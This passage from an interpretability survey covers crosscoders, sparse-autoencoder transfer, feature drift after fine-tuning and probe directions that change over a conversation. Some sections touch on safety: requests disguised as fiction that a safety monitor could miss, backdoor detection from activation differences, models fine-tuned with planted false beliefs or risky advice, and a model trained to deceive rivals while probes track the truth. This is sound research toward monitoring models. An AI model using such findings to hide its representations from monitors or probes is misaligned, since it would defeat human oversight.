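| Chat-only, but with a ratio above 0.6 | 2,132 (67%) | 1 (0.7%) |
| Both ratios below 0.4 | 201 | 979 |
| Both ratios below 0.2 | 13 | 301 |

By this test, about two-thirds of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents were false, compared with one of the BatchTopK crosscoder's. This leaves L1 with 1,044 and BatchTopK with 133 at a lenient cutoff ratio of 0.6. With stricter cutoffs, BatchTopK has many more chat-specific latents than L1. Most of BatchTopK's must have relative norm scores below 0.9, so the usual definition of chat-only misses them.

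The same pattern appeared in two Llama models. It was more extreme with narrower fine-tuning. When Minder and colleagues compared a reasoning model before and after further reinforcement learning, the L1 crosscoder identified 59 latents as exclusive to the later model, 58 of them falsely. The BatchTopK crosscoder identified none. For a medical version of Gemma, the L1 crosscoder identified 246, 235 of them falsely, and BatchTopK again identified none. Narrow training may mostly adjust existing features, or the crosscoder may miss small changes.

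They also tested whether the latents matter for the chat model's behaviour. They took the base model's activation, added some latents' contributions to the chat model, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers:

h = h_base + the sum of fⱼcⱼ over the chosen latents

They then measured the KL divergence between this hybrid's next-token probabilities and the chat model's. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Replacing all the base model's latents with the chat model's versions reduced it by 59% over full responses and by 78% over nine tokens near the start.

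For BatchTopK, the relative norm score predicted well which latents mattered. Near the start of the response, the higher-scoring half of its top 3,176 latents reduced the divergence by 50%, and the lower half by 6%. For L1, the higher-scoring half did no better than the lower half, and sometimes worse. This makes sense if many of its latents are wrongly classified as chat-only, because adding a concept that the base activation already contains makes that concept too strong. When Minder and colleagues ranked the L1 latents by latent scaling instead, the top half did almost as well as BatchTopK's.

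The crosscoder fails to reconstruct part of the chat activation, and over full responses, that part reduced the divergence slightly more than the part it did reconstruct. Much of the difference it found is concentrated on the special tokens that mark turns in a conversation, where about 40% of BatchTopK's chat-only latents are mainly active. Using the chat model's activations at only those tokens worked at least as well as adding the best half of the latents.

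Still, many of these latents have clear meanings. One has an activation of about 76 on a question about how to build a bomb and zero on an insult about French people, while another has the opposite pattern. When steered with the first, the model said it couldn't provide instructions for making cheese at home, but then described the process.

### Shared latents can hide a change in input role

A crosscoder computes one activation per token for each latent and uses it for both models, so a shared latent is active on the same text in both. The latent's decoder vectors for the two models can differ in length and direction, but the crosscoder can't show that fine-tuning has changed which inputs activate a feature.

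Suppose a latent for harmful requests has an activation of 1 on 100 tokens. The base model represents harmfulness equally strongly on all of them, but after fine-tuning, the chat model no longer represents it on five, all in requests disguised as fiction. If we ignore the sparsity constraint, the best chat vector is 0.95 times as long as the base vector. This gives a relative norm score of 0.475, so the latent counts as shared, and the dictionary assigns an activation of 1 to both models on all 100 tokens. The change shows up only as a slightly larger reconstruction error on the five tokens, which are the ones a safety monitor most needs to catch.

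A crosscoder can mistake one shared feature for two separate ones when the models use it on very different inputs. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues created artificial activations for two models that had the same features but didn't always use them on the same inputs. When a feature was rarely active in both models at once, the crosscoder represented it as two features, one exclusive to each model. A researcher would conclude that fine-tuning had removed one concept and added another, when it had only changed which inputs the model used a single concept on.

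Something like this probably happens in real models. In their L1 crosscoder for Gemma, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs, each with one base-only and one chat-only latent, whose written vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents were mainly active in different contexts. Some latents that look like decoupling errors may therefore reflect a real difference in which inputs activate them.

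Latent scaling can't fully separate these cases either, because it averages over all the tokens on which a latent is active. A ratio of 0.7 could mean the base model represents the concept at full strength on 70% of those tokens, or at 70% strength on all of them. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that the crosscoder can't distinguish new latents from old ones that now activate on different tokens.

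BatchTopK doesn't solve this problem, and it favours shared latents. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, takes priority over one that reduces it by 1.0 in only one model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive latents in their L1 crosscoders were active about ten times as often as shared ones and responded to unrelated things. They think similar competition explains this, because an exclusive latent has to cover more text to be learned. When they set aside about 4% of the dictionary for shared latents with a reduced penalty, most of the exclusive latents became easier to interpret.

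### Newer ways to compare the models

Most crosscoders from 2026 still give each latent a single activation shared by all the models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), for example, only changes which latents can write to which model, by reserving some for each model in advance. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses BatchTopK to avoid the L1 errors but keeps the shared activation.

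Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, added a term to the crosscoder loss that rewards predicting the difference between the two models' activations using only latents outside a designated shared group. They tested the method on ten models that researchers had fine-tuned to have a known quirk, such as a false belief about baking or a tendency to give risky financial advice. For each of the ten models, it found a latent that controlled the quirk, while older crosscoders did so for only four to six. When they compared two identical models, every non-shared latent had vectors of nearly equal length in both, so the extra term doesn't seem to create false differences.

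The latents that Kassem and colleagues found also affected the original models. Without steering, one original model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. When they steered it with the latent from the fine-tuned version, it endorsed the claim. A latent can therefore be almost exclusive to the fine-tuned model by its relative norm score and still affect the original model's output.

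A simpler option is to train an ordinary SAE on the difference between the chat and base models' activations, h_chat − h_base. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) proposes this for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a trigger, because the change itself is what matters for that task. If a feature falls from 5 to 0 on some text, the difference contains −5 along its direction, so a change in input role is visible. But a fall from 10 to 5 also gives −5, so the original activations are needed to tell whether the feature is still present.

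Measuring a latent's input role separately in each model requires computing its activations from that model alone. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) does this for models from different families. It maps their activations into a common space, then applies one SAE to each model's activations separately, keeping the 32 strongest latents each time. On the same text, the number of latents active in both models of a pair, divided by the number active in either, was 0.59 to 0.61, so about 24 of each model's 32 latents were shared. The other eight could reflect real differences between the models or errors in the maps. Applying this approach to a base model and its chat version would test the crosscoder's built-in assumption that a latent has the same input role in both.

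*Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, instead starts with an SAE for the base model and continues training it on the fine-tuned model, so each latent in the new dictionary descends from the latent with the same index in the old one. Both a latent's detecting vector and its written vector can change. A latent might also change only because the SAE was trained on new text. As Barez and colleagues explain, the method therefore changes the model and the text in separate steps, and attributes to fine-tuning only features that appear when the SAE has been trained on the fine-tuned model processing the new text.

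*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) uses stage-wise diffing to study language models trained to process images. Typically, about 5% of latents counted as adapted. The study argues that a shared dictionary would average away some of these changes. But the method assumes that training changes individual features rather than rotating the whole residual stream.

### Modelling only what training changed

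All these methods compare activations. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, compare computations instead. They studied Qwen2.5-Math-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a version of it trained to write long chains of reasoning. At each layer, they kept the base model's MLP and trained a small transcoder, T, to supply what fine-tuning had changed:

MLP_base(x) + T(x) ≈ MLP_reasoning(x)

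Everything else, including attention, came from the reasoning model. The control, a hybrid with the same parts but no transcoders, behaved much like the base model. In 28.5% of cases, its most likely next token differed from the reasoning model's. Adding transcoders with an average of only 0.1 active latents per layer and token reduced this to 13.6%, and adding ones with 10 reduced it to 9.2%. With transcoders, the hybrid wrote answers about as long as the reasoning model's and typically recovered 50% to 90% of that model's gains in accuracy.

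A latent in such an adapter represents a change in what the MLP does. If it is labeled "equations", the reasoning model's MLP responds to equations in a new way, though the base model may already have represented them. When a language model sorted a sample of the latents by the text that activates them, it classed only 8.6% as related to reasoning, 37% as related to technical subjects, and about 48% as related to general language.

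Hu and colleagues then looked at why the reasoning model so often writes "Wait". In one example, it had just reached the correct answer to a maths problem, 70, and "Wait" was still the most likely next token. They drew an attribution graph with the adapter's latents as nodes, treating the base model's MLPs as part of the connections between them. The latents that contributed most to "Wait" promote words of hesitation. They received some input from latents active on the prompt's formatting tokens, but very little from other adapter latents. Most of the rest of their input came from the text through the base model's MLPs. The graph showed no meaningful contribution from the proposed answer and no latents that seemed to check it.

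Fine-tuning appears to have mostly given existing representations a new output role. Hu and colleagues identified 4,812 hesitation latents and 811 formatting latents, together 2.4% of the adapter. They tested the two groups by removing them from the adapter or adding them to the hybrid.

| Model | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Full adapter | 5.5 |
| Without hesitation latents | 1.5 |
| Without either group | 0.5 |
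| Hybrid with only formatting latents | 0.2 |
| Hybrid with only hesitation latents | 1.5 |
| Hybrid with both groups | 8.2 |

The first result is unsurprising because the hesitation latents were chosen for promoting words like "wait". The additions to the hybrid are more informative because adding both groups together had a much larger effect than the sum of adding each alone. Adding or removing 50,000 random latents had less effect than changing these 5,623. Removing both groups also shortened answers by more than half without reducing accuracy on three of four benchmarks. On the fourth, a set of competition maths problems, accuracy fell from 26% to 20%.

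The evidence that the representations were already in the base model is less direct. The adapter's latents take their input from the residual stream, which also contains the output of the reasoning model's attention, and fine-tuning had changed that attention. The hybrid shows that those changes don't produce hesitation by themselves, but they could still supply some of the information that the hesitation latents use. Running the same latents on the base model's activations would show how much of what activates them was there before fine-tuning.

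## What fine-tuning does to existing features

A direct way to test whether fine-tuning preserves a model's features is to run an SAE trained on the base model, unchanged, on the chat model's activations. If the SAE can still reconstruct them, fine-tuning has probably kept most of the SAE's directions. But good reconstruction doesn't show that the latents' labels still hold, because a latent can keep helping to reconstruct activations even if it now activates on different text.

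### Old dictionaries in new models

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, tested whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the base version of Mistral-7B also works on the chat version. They replaced the chat model's activations at a middle layer with an SAE's reconstruction and measured the next-token loss. The loss was 1.70 with the original activations, 1.78 with an SAE trained on the chat model, and 1.80 with one trained on the base model. Setting the activations to zero instead gave a loss of 10.37.

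The loss doesn't fully reflect how much worse the base model's SAE works on the chat model. That SAE left 39% of the variation in the chat model's activations unexplained, compared with 31% for the chat model's own SAE. It also used an average of 126 latents at a time on the chat model, up from 95 on the base model.

Kissane and colleagues had to exclude some unusually long activations, less than 1% of the total, because the old SAE failed badly on them. Most were on the marker at the start of the text. Training the old SAE on another 5 million tokens fixed the problem, whereas training a new one took 800 million. Reusing the old SAE also worked in a small Qwen model, but it failed in the first version of Gemma 2B, where fine-tuning had changed the weights more than usual. They didn't check whether the repaired SAE's latents were still interpretable.

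A follow-up project, *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, recorded each latent's activation on the same ordinary text before and after fine-tuning, then correlated the two. In a Mistral model fine-tuned on maths problems, the average correlation was 0.958, so most latents still responded to much the same parts of that text. But the text came from the SAE's own training data, and the result might not hold on maths problems.

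In a Gemma model fine-tuned on Python code, the average correlation was 0.39, and the unexplained variance rose from 0.03 to more than 11. This made the dictionary useless for reconstruction, but about 10% of its latents still had correlations above 0.8. The project treats this as possible noise. If it isn't noise, some latents can still activate on the same inputs even when the dictionary no longer works for reconstruction.

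A later correction withdrew the project's claim that output roles had survived in both models. The measure projected the same SAE decoder vectors onto each model's vocabulary. The high scores therefore showed that fine-tuning had barely changed the final step from activations to words, but they did not show whether the model still wrote the feature in the same direction.

### Feature drift

*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) proposes that these successes occur because fine-tuning keeps a model's old features, though it changes when and how strongly they are active. This differs from the obvious explanation, that fine-tuning hardly changes the model's activations.

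Galichin and colleagues trained SAEs on the base versions of six models (two each from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families) at an early, a middle and a late layer. They then changed the text and the model one at a time. Switching from web text to conversations while keeping the base model raised unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching to the chat model as well added another 2% to 3%. Most of the total degradation of 7% to 8% therefore came from the change of text, not from fine-tuning. The Qwen models showed hardly any degradation, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the conversations in Qwen's pretraining data.

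To test their explanation, they picked out tokens on which the base and chat activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. On them they calculated two ratios:

explained ratio = ‖h_chat − ĥ_chat‖² / ‖h_chat − h_base‖²

intersection ratio = |F_base ∩ F_chat| / |F_base ∪ F_chat|

Here ĥ_chat is the base SAE's reconstruction of the chat activation, and F_base and F_chat are the sets of latents active in each model on the same token. An explained ratio below 1 means the reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is. The observed values ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

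The intersection ratio was 0.1 to 0.5. Each SAE keeps 100 latents active per token, so if the two models share s of them, the ratio is s / (200 − s). The models shared between 18 and 67 active latents. Galichin and colleagues conclude that the old dictionary still describes the chat model, but with different entries.

The ratios are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Suppose both activations have length 10 and a cosine similarity of 0.8, so their squared distance is 40. If the SAE's squared error is 20, the explained ratio is 0.5, whether the SAE makes that same error on the base model or half of the error comes from a new feature that has no latent in the dictionary.

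The intersection ratio needs a baseline. An SAE that keeps the 100 strongest latents will replace some of the weakest of them after even a small change to the activations, and these tokens were chosen because their activations had changed a lot. Adding a random change of the same size to the base activations would show how much turnover to expect without meaningful drift.

### The refusal direction in Gemma 2 2B

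Base models don't reliably refuse harmful requests, but chat models do. Galichin and colleagues used this difference as a case study in Gemma 2 2B. They computed a refusal direction in the chat model as the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless requests at the last token before the response. Then they looked for old latents that could account for this direction.

In each model, they measured how much more active each latent in the base SAE was on harmful requests than on harmless ones. They then took the k latents with the largest difference and found the non-negative combination of their written vectors closest to the refusal direction. The table gives the cosine similarity between this combination and the refusal direction.

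| Number of latents | Chosen from the base model | Chosen from the chat model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| 32 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| 64 | 0.34 | 0.51 |

Only 5 of the 64 latents appeared in both the base model's list and the chat model's list. In causal tests on the chat model, the direction built from the chat model's latents influenced refusal much more than the one built from the base model's. Galichin and colleagues take these results as evidence that safety training repurposes existing features.

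A cosine similarity of 0.51 is well above chance, since 64 random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions would reach about √(64/2304) ≈ 0.17. But the 64 latents account for only 0.51², or about 26%, of the refusal direction's squared length. The other 74% could include a feature that the base model didn't have.

It could equally consist of many more old latents, because the similarity was still rising at 64. Reconstruction alone can't settle this, because the dictionary has 65,536 written vectors, far more than the 2,304 needed to span the space, so some combination of them will almost certainly equal any direction, including a completely new one. Testing the claim that nothing new was learned therefore requires a limit on the number of latents, and the answer could change with the limit. Minder and colleagues also used a crosscoder two layers earlier in the same model and found chat-only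 latents connected with refusal, which is further evidence against the view that fine-tuning only reuses existing latents.

The comparison between the two lists also favours the chat model's latents, because both the target direction and the choice of those latents came from the chat model's activations. The two models also received the requests in different formats, one with a chat template and the other with a plain line break, so some of the turnover may come from the text. This is a serious possibility because the text mattered more than the model in the earlier reconstruction results. Running both models on the same format would separate the effect of the text from that of the model.

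### Whether a reused latent keeps its label

The claim that fine-tuning recombines existing concepts depends on what the recruited latents meant before fine-tuning. Galichin and colleagues don't report the latents' earlier labels, or whether those labels fit what the latents do now.

Suppose a latent was active in the base model on phrases like "I'm sorry, but", and a researcher labelled it "apologies". In the chat model, it is also active at the end of a harmful request, before the model has written anything. The label no longer describes what activates the latent on these inputs, because the text contains no apology, but it may still describe what the latent makes the model write. The latent may also still be active on every apology in ordinary text, in which case rechecking the label on the old examples would reveal no problem.

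*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) explains why standard labels can't show whether a feature's output role has survived fine-tuning. The labels summarise the contexts in which a latent is active, but they don't specify what would change in the model's computation without it.

If the recruited latent had been labelled "chess openings", the chat model would be reusing an old direction, but it would be misleading to call that reusing an old concept. Researchers could tell these cases apart by labelling each recruited latent using only the base model's text, then asking someone to predict from the label which new prompts will activate it in the chat model. If the predictions fail, the old label does not describe the latent's new role.

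Summary statistics can miss such changes entirely. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) runs one fixed SAE on every checkpoint of a training run and defines a latent's drift as the change in its average activation:

Δ = (average activation at the last step) − (average activation at the first step)

It also tracks the share of examples on which the latent is active. Suppose half of the examples are French and half English, and a latent has an activation of 1 on all the French ones and 0 on the rest. If training reverses this, the average is 0.5 both times and the latent is active on half of the examples both times. Neither measure changes, although the label "French text" is now wrong on every example. *From Weights to Features* (2026) instead averages the size of the change on each input,

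average of |f(x; after) − f(x; before)|

which would be 1 in this case.

### Similar activations with different latents

Measures of whole activations can miss changes too. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) took a Gemma 3 1B model already fine-tuned for chat and fine-tuned it further on four tasks separately, then applied a fixed SAE to the activations from before and after. The table gives average cosine similarities at layer 22 of 26.

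| Task | Examples | Activations | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 2,000 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Maths word problems | 2,000 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 2,000 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 50 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The latents changed less at earlier layers. On the first task, their similarity was 0.874 at layer 7.

The two columns are consistent. Suppose the activation on some token changes from (10, 2, 0) to (10, 0, 2). The cosine similarity is 100/104, or 0.96. If 10 is a constant that every activation contains, the SAE subtracts it before encoding. A latent that reads the second entry then goes from 2 to 0, and one that reads the third goes from 0 to 2, so the similarity of the two sparse codes is zero. A large component that carries no information about the input can therefore make activations look stable when every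 active latent has changed.

Sparse codes can also exaggerate a change. If a latent has a threshold of 1 and its input falls from 1.05 to 0.95, its activation drops from 1.05 to 0. Chopra's latent similarities probably reflect both real changes and these jumps. Comparing them with the effect of a random change of the same size would again help to separate the two.

To see which features the training had disturbed, Chopra nudged the original activations along the main directions of change, found the latents that switched on or off most often, and looked up their published labels. Latents for computer code made up 5 of the 20 selected at layer 22 after training on maths and 4 of the 10 after training on sentence pairs, though neither task involves code. These samples are small, so they are weak evidence about what fine-tuning does in general.

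Chopra also concludes that safety training mostly alters early layers, but this seems to come from the counting method. The method always selects ten latents per unusual direction, so the 30 latents it selected for safety training at layer 7 correspond to three directions, and the 10 at layer 22 correspond to one. The similarities show the usual pattern for safety training, with larger changes at layer 22 than at layer 7.

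### Where the changes fall

Fine-tuning can change some SAE latents much more than others. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a small set of worked maths problems and ranked the latents of a fixed SAE by how much they had changed. The top 100 accounted for 25% of the total change. Their labels would be good ones to recheck first, although the other latents account for three-quarters of the change.

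The model's accuracy on maths fell quickly when the most-changed latents were set to zero, but not when random latents were. Random latents are a weak control because most latents are inactive on most text, so zeroing them does nothing. Latents that are equally active on maths but changed little would be a fairer comparison.

Zhang and colleagues also put worked solutions in the prompt without changing the model's weights. Of the 100 latents that changed most under fine-tuning, 57 were also among the 100 that changed most with the longer prompt. Much of what looks like drift after training can therefore happen without further training, just because the input text is different.

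Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, use a toy model to explain which features training is likely to move. Each feature i has a vector φᵢ, and a task reads the features with a vector w. When the model trains on a new task, the expected change in a feature's vector is

Δφᵢ = −η (Σⱼ (w·φⱼ) E[fᵢfⱼ] − E[y fᵢ]) w

where η is the step size, fᵢ is the feature's activation and y is the correct answer. If the feature is never active on the new task, both terms in the brackets are zero and its vector stays where it is. (Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks weights during training, could still weaken it.) The vector moves most when the new task needs the feature to count towards the opposite answer from before.

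A feature may still be intact after it moves. As in the earlier quarter-turn example, the only problem may be that a later layer still reads along the old direction. Masip and colleagues call this readout misalignment, and it affects an old SAE or probe in the same way.

The toy model stores each feature's vector separately, so training on maths can't disturb a feature for French if no French appears in the maths data. In real networks, many features share the same weights, so an update for one can move others. If Chopra's result about code latents holds up in larger samples, shared weights would be a likely cause.

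### The cost of keeping an old dictionary

Drift can also build up over repeated rounds of training. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied an extreme case, in which a model trains on text it wrote itself and the resulting model writes the text for the next round. They repeated this for five generations of about 5 million tokens each.

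In each generation, Gupte and colleagues trained one model on synthetic text and a control on the same number of tokens of real text, both starting from the same model. They needed the control because any further training might make an SAE fit the model less well. They define damage as how much worse an SAE does on the model trained on synthetic text than on the control.

They analyse staleness with a linear autoencoder, a simplified SAE that projects activations onto k directions at right angles to one another. Let Σₜ be the covariance matrix of the activations at generation t, let P₀ be the projection that was best at the start, and let Pₜ be the best one now. The reconstruction error of a projection P is the variation that it leaves out, L(P; Σ) = tr[(I − P)Σ], where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The cost of keeping the old dictionary is

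S(t) = L(P₀; Σₜ) − L(Pₜ; Σₜ) = tr[(Pₜ − P₀)Σₜ]

This is never negative, because Pₜ is the best projection for the current activations.

Suppose activations in two dimensions have a variance of 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second. With k = 1, the best projection keeps the first axis and leaves an error of 1. If training rotates the whole pattern by an angle θ, a new dictionary would still have an error of 1, but the old one would have an error of 9 sin²θ + cos²θ, which is 8 sin²θ higher. The difference is about 0.24 at 10 degrees and 4 at 45 degrees. If training instead raises the variance along the first axis from 9 to 16 without rotating anything, the old dictionary has the same error as a new one. In this simplified setting, the old dictionary becomes worse than a new one when the main directions move, but not when activations grow stronger along the same directions.

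### Why a repaired dictionary can lose its labels

Gupte and colleagues show that training an outdated dictionary further on the new model can restore its reconstruction quality without restoring its latents.

Let the k columns of W be the dictionary's written vectors, so that the code is z = Wᵀh and the reconstruction is WWᵀh. Let Q be any orthogonal matrix, and replace W with WQ. The new reconstruction is

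(WQ)(WQ)ᵀh = WQQᵀWᵀh = WWᵀh

which is the same as before for every input. But the code is now Qᵀz, so each latent is a mixture of the old ones.

For example, take two latents, one that is 1 for French and −1 for English, and another that is 1 for polite text and −1 for rude text. A 45-degree rotation with

Q = (1/√2) × [1 −1; 1 1]

turns the code (z₁, z₂) into ((z₁ + z₂)/√2, (z₂ − z₁)/√2).

| Text | Old latents | New latents |
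|---|---|---|
| Polite French | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |
| Rude French | (1, −1) | (0, −1.41) |
| Polite English | (−1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| Rude English | (−1, −1) | (−1.41, 0) |

The first old latent always identifies French. The first new latent is positive for polite French, negative for rude English, and zero for rude French and polite English. If the four kinds of text are equally common, a classifier that uses only this latent has to guess on half of the texts, so its accuracy is 75%. A probe that subtracts the second new latent from the first classifies every text correctly. The dictionary therefore still contains the information about French, but no single latent identifies French text.

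A linear autoencoder has no sparsity constraint, so it can reconstruct equally well with any axes within a subspace. An SAE can't rotate freely, because its training favors axes that keep most latents at zero. An SAE also has many more latents than the activation has dimensions. Sparsity doesn't always protect the label, though. In the example, the rotated code has one nonzero entry for each text and the original has two, so a sparse objective would favor the mixtures. Gupte and colleagues present the proof as showing that reconstruction can stay accurate when labels no longer hold. How often this happens has to be measured by experiment.

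### Five generations of Pythia and Gemma

By the fifth generation, both models were worse at predicting real text. Their perplexity, the exponential of the next-token loss, was 2.13 times the control's for Pythia-160M and 1.46 times for Gemma 2 2B.

Gupte and colleagues tested one layer of Pythia with dictionaries of three sizes and three designs. For every size and design, the original SAEs reconstructed activations less accurately with each generation, and the decline was largest for the largest dictionary. Training the SAEs further on the new model's activations closed most of the gap.

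They then trained probes for 35 classification tasks, such as recognising a language or the topic of a news story, using either a few latents or all of them. Probes with access to every latent did about as well as in the control. Those limited to one, two or five latents did worse, and the gap was largest for a single latent. Repairing the SAE didn't close the gap. This is consistent with the rotation argument, since the information survives but is less concentrated in a few latents. It doesn't prove that a rotation was the cause, because a concept could also spread out if the fine-tuned model represents it less cleanly.

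In Gemma, by contrast, the old SAE still worked well at layer 5 in every generation, did moderately worse at layer 12, and did much worse at layer 19. Training the SAE further nearly eliminated the reconstruction gap at all three layers. Probes with few latents showed lasting damage only at layer 12 with the old SAE, and further training largely fixed them. At layer 19, where reconstruction had worsened most, the probe results rose and fell without a clear trend. So there is no firm evidence in Gemma that concepts spread over more latents.

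Gupte and colleagues also removed selected latents to see whether this changed particular classifications without affecting others. In Pythia, one of these tests showed damage that further training the SAE didn't consistently remove, and another showed almost no damage. Results in Gemma were similarly mixed.

The models may differ partly because training changed their weights by different amounts. Gemma had a lower learning rate, and its weights were stored at a precision that can round very small updates to zero. Each sequence of generations ran only once per model, so we don't know how much the results would vary with another random seed.

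These figures probably understate the problem for someone who keeps using an old SAE. Damage excludes any staleness that also appeared in the control, and further training on real text changed Pythia too, raising its perplexity from 23 to about 30. However, training only on a model's own output is harsher than the usual practice of mixing such text with human writing.

### Fine-tuning with the features held fixed

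Developers could also try to prevent drift during training. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) tried this with CLIP, an OpenAI model that maps pictures and captions into the same space. They trained an SAE on the original model's representations of pictures, froze the SAE, and then fine-tuned the model with two extra penalties to classify ImageNet photographs.

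Let Δh be the change in a picture's activation since the start of fine-tuning and Δz the change in its sparse code. The first penalty is

‖Δh − W_dec Δz‖²

which is large when the activation changes in a way that the old dictionary can't express. The second is the total activation of all latents that were inactive on that picture in the original model, divided by the size of the dictionary. Latents that were already active can become stronger or weaker without any cost. Morelli and colleagues call the method SAE-FT.

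The table compares it with ordinary fine-tuning and with a simpler penalty on ‖Δh‖². The third column gives the overlap between the latents active in the original and fine-tuned models. The last column is the average over four harder versions of ImageNet, such as one made of sketches.

| Model | Unexplained variance | Latent overlap | ImageNet accuracy | Harder versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.22 | 1.00 | 68.3% | 59.5% |
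| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.28 | 0.19 | 81.3% | 59.1% |
| Penalty on any change | 0.23 | 0.67 | 82.8% | 64.5% |
| SAE-FT | 0.25 | 0.78 | 82.9% | 64.6% |

The result for ordinary fine-tuning is a clear exception to the idea that old dictionaries usually carry over. The old SAE's unexplained variance was above 1, so it did worse than a constant guess would have. A rotation of the activations can't fully explain this, because rotations don't affect CKA, and the CKA between the original and fine-tuned activations was only 0.40. Together with the results for the first Gemma 2B and the maths version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, this suggests that whether a model keeps its features depends a lot on how much fine-tuning changes the model.

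Both penalties prevented the collapse and gave almost the same accuracy, but SAE-FT's changes are easier to describe. For one photograph of a pirate ship, the original model's most active latent was for schooners and its second most active was for pirate ships, and the model classified the image as a schooner. After SAE-FT, both latents were still active but their order was reversed, and the model classified the image correctly.

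However, the method rewards the model for scoring well on the same dictionary that Morelli and colleagues later used to measure success. A high overlap shows that the penalty worked, but it is weaker evidence that the labels are still accurate. Someone could test this by relabelling the latents from the fine-tuned model's activations and comparing the new labels with the old ones. The penalties also don't constrain how the latents affect the output, because the classifier that reads these activations is trained at the same time.

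*From Weights to Features* applies the idea to language models. It trains a LoRA on one task after another and penalises latents at a chosen layer for moving away from their values in the base model. The penalty restricts both whether and how strongly each latent is active, so it protects the input role more tightly than SAE-FT does, at least on the text used in training. It does not directly limit how later layers use those latents.

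## How a direction's meaning changes during a conversation

A direction can stop matching its label even when nobody changes the weights. A transformer's attention modules copy information from earlier tokens into the current activation, so the same question produces different activations at the start of a conversation and after twenty messages. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) followed a direction for factual answers through several conversations. The direction kept ranking true answers above false ones for basic science, but came to rank false answers above true ones for the topic under discussion.

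### A direction for factual answers

Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind mainly used Gemma 3 27B, an open chat model from Google. They prepared yes/no questions for which "yes" was correct as often as "no", so a direction that only detected the word "Yes" would be useless. Some were general questions about basic science, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, or about what kind of system the model is. Others were about the topic of a particular conversation.

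They gave the model each question twice, once with "Yes" already filled in as its answer and once with "No", and recorded the activation at the answer token. They then trained a probe on 90% of the general questions to distinguish factual answers from non-factual ones. If φ(q, a) is the probe's score for answer a to question q, the margin score is

margin = Σ [φ(q, correct answer) − φ(q, wrong answer)]

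where the sum runs over the questions in a set.

Suppose "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2 on the question about sound, and "Yes" scores 2 and "No" scores −1 on whether the Earth is larger than the Moon. The margin is 5 + 3 = 8. If the two answers about sound later swap scores, the margin becomes −5 + 3 = −2, although the probe still ranks the answers about the Earth correctly. If every score instead falls by 4, the margin is still 8, but all four scores are now negative, so a classifier with its cutoff at zero would classify every answer as false. Lampinen and colleagues saw both the reversal and some of this general fall in one conversation.

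### Opposite day

In the first test, the user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The scripted replies comply, claiming for example that the Earth is larger than the sun. After three exchanges, the margin on held-out science questions was negative. A direction for ethical answers also flipped. Both results recurred in Qwen3 14B, with more noise.

Gemma's own answers flipped too. It answered 99.0% of the general questions correctly with no prior conversation and 11.8% in the opposite-day conversation. Since a chat model normally gives the true answer, a probe trained on ordinary questions could be detecting either the truth or the answer expected in that conversation.

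*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls this ambiguity perfect aliasing and demonstrates it with a game. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true answer and the required answer are identical, so a probe trained only on ally prompts gets the same labels whether it is meant to detect the truth or the required answer. With a rival, the two answers are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for them must add up to 1.

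Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B until it deceived rivals every time. At the last layer, a probe trained on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth with rivals, which someone might take as a sign that the model had hidden or lost the truth. A probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations. (It had twice as many examples, and it may only be reading a copy of the bit from the prompt.)

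Lampinen and colleagues used a similar remedy, adding opposite-day versions of the general questions, labelled by factual truth, to the training set and refitting the direction. If one direction ranks true answers higher both with and without the opposite-day game, then the original probe found the wrong direction, and the first flip doesn't require any change in how the model represents facts.

### Conversations about consciousness and chakras

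They then tried the refitted direction on two longer conversations. In one, published by other researchers, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. Gemma had written neither conversation, but the researchers replayed both as though it had.

The margin on general questions stayed roughly the same in both conversations, while the margin on questions about the topic became negative. The original direction, without the opposite-day training, gave similar results. The table shows how often Gemma itself answered correctly.

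| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness | Chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
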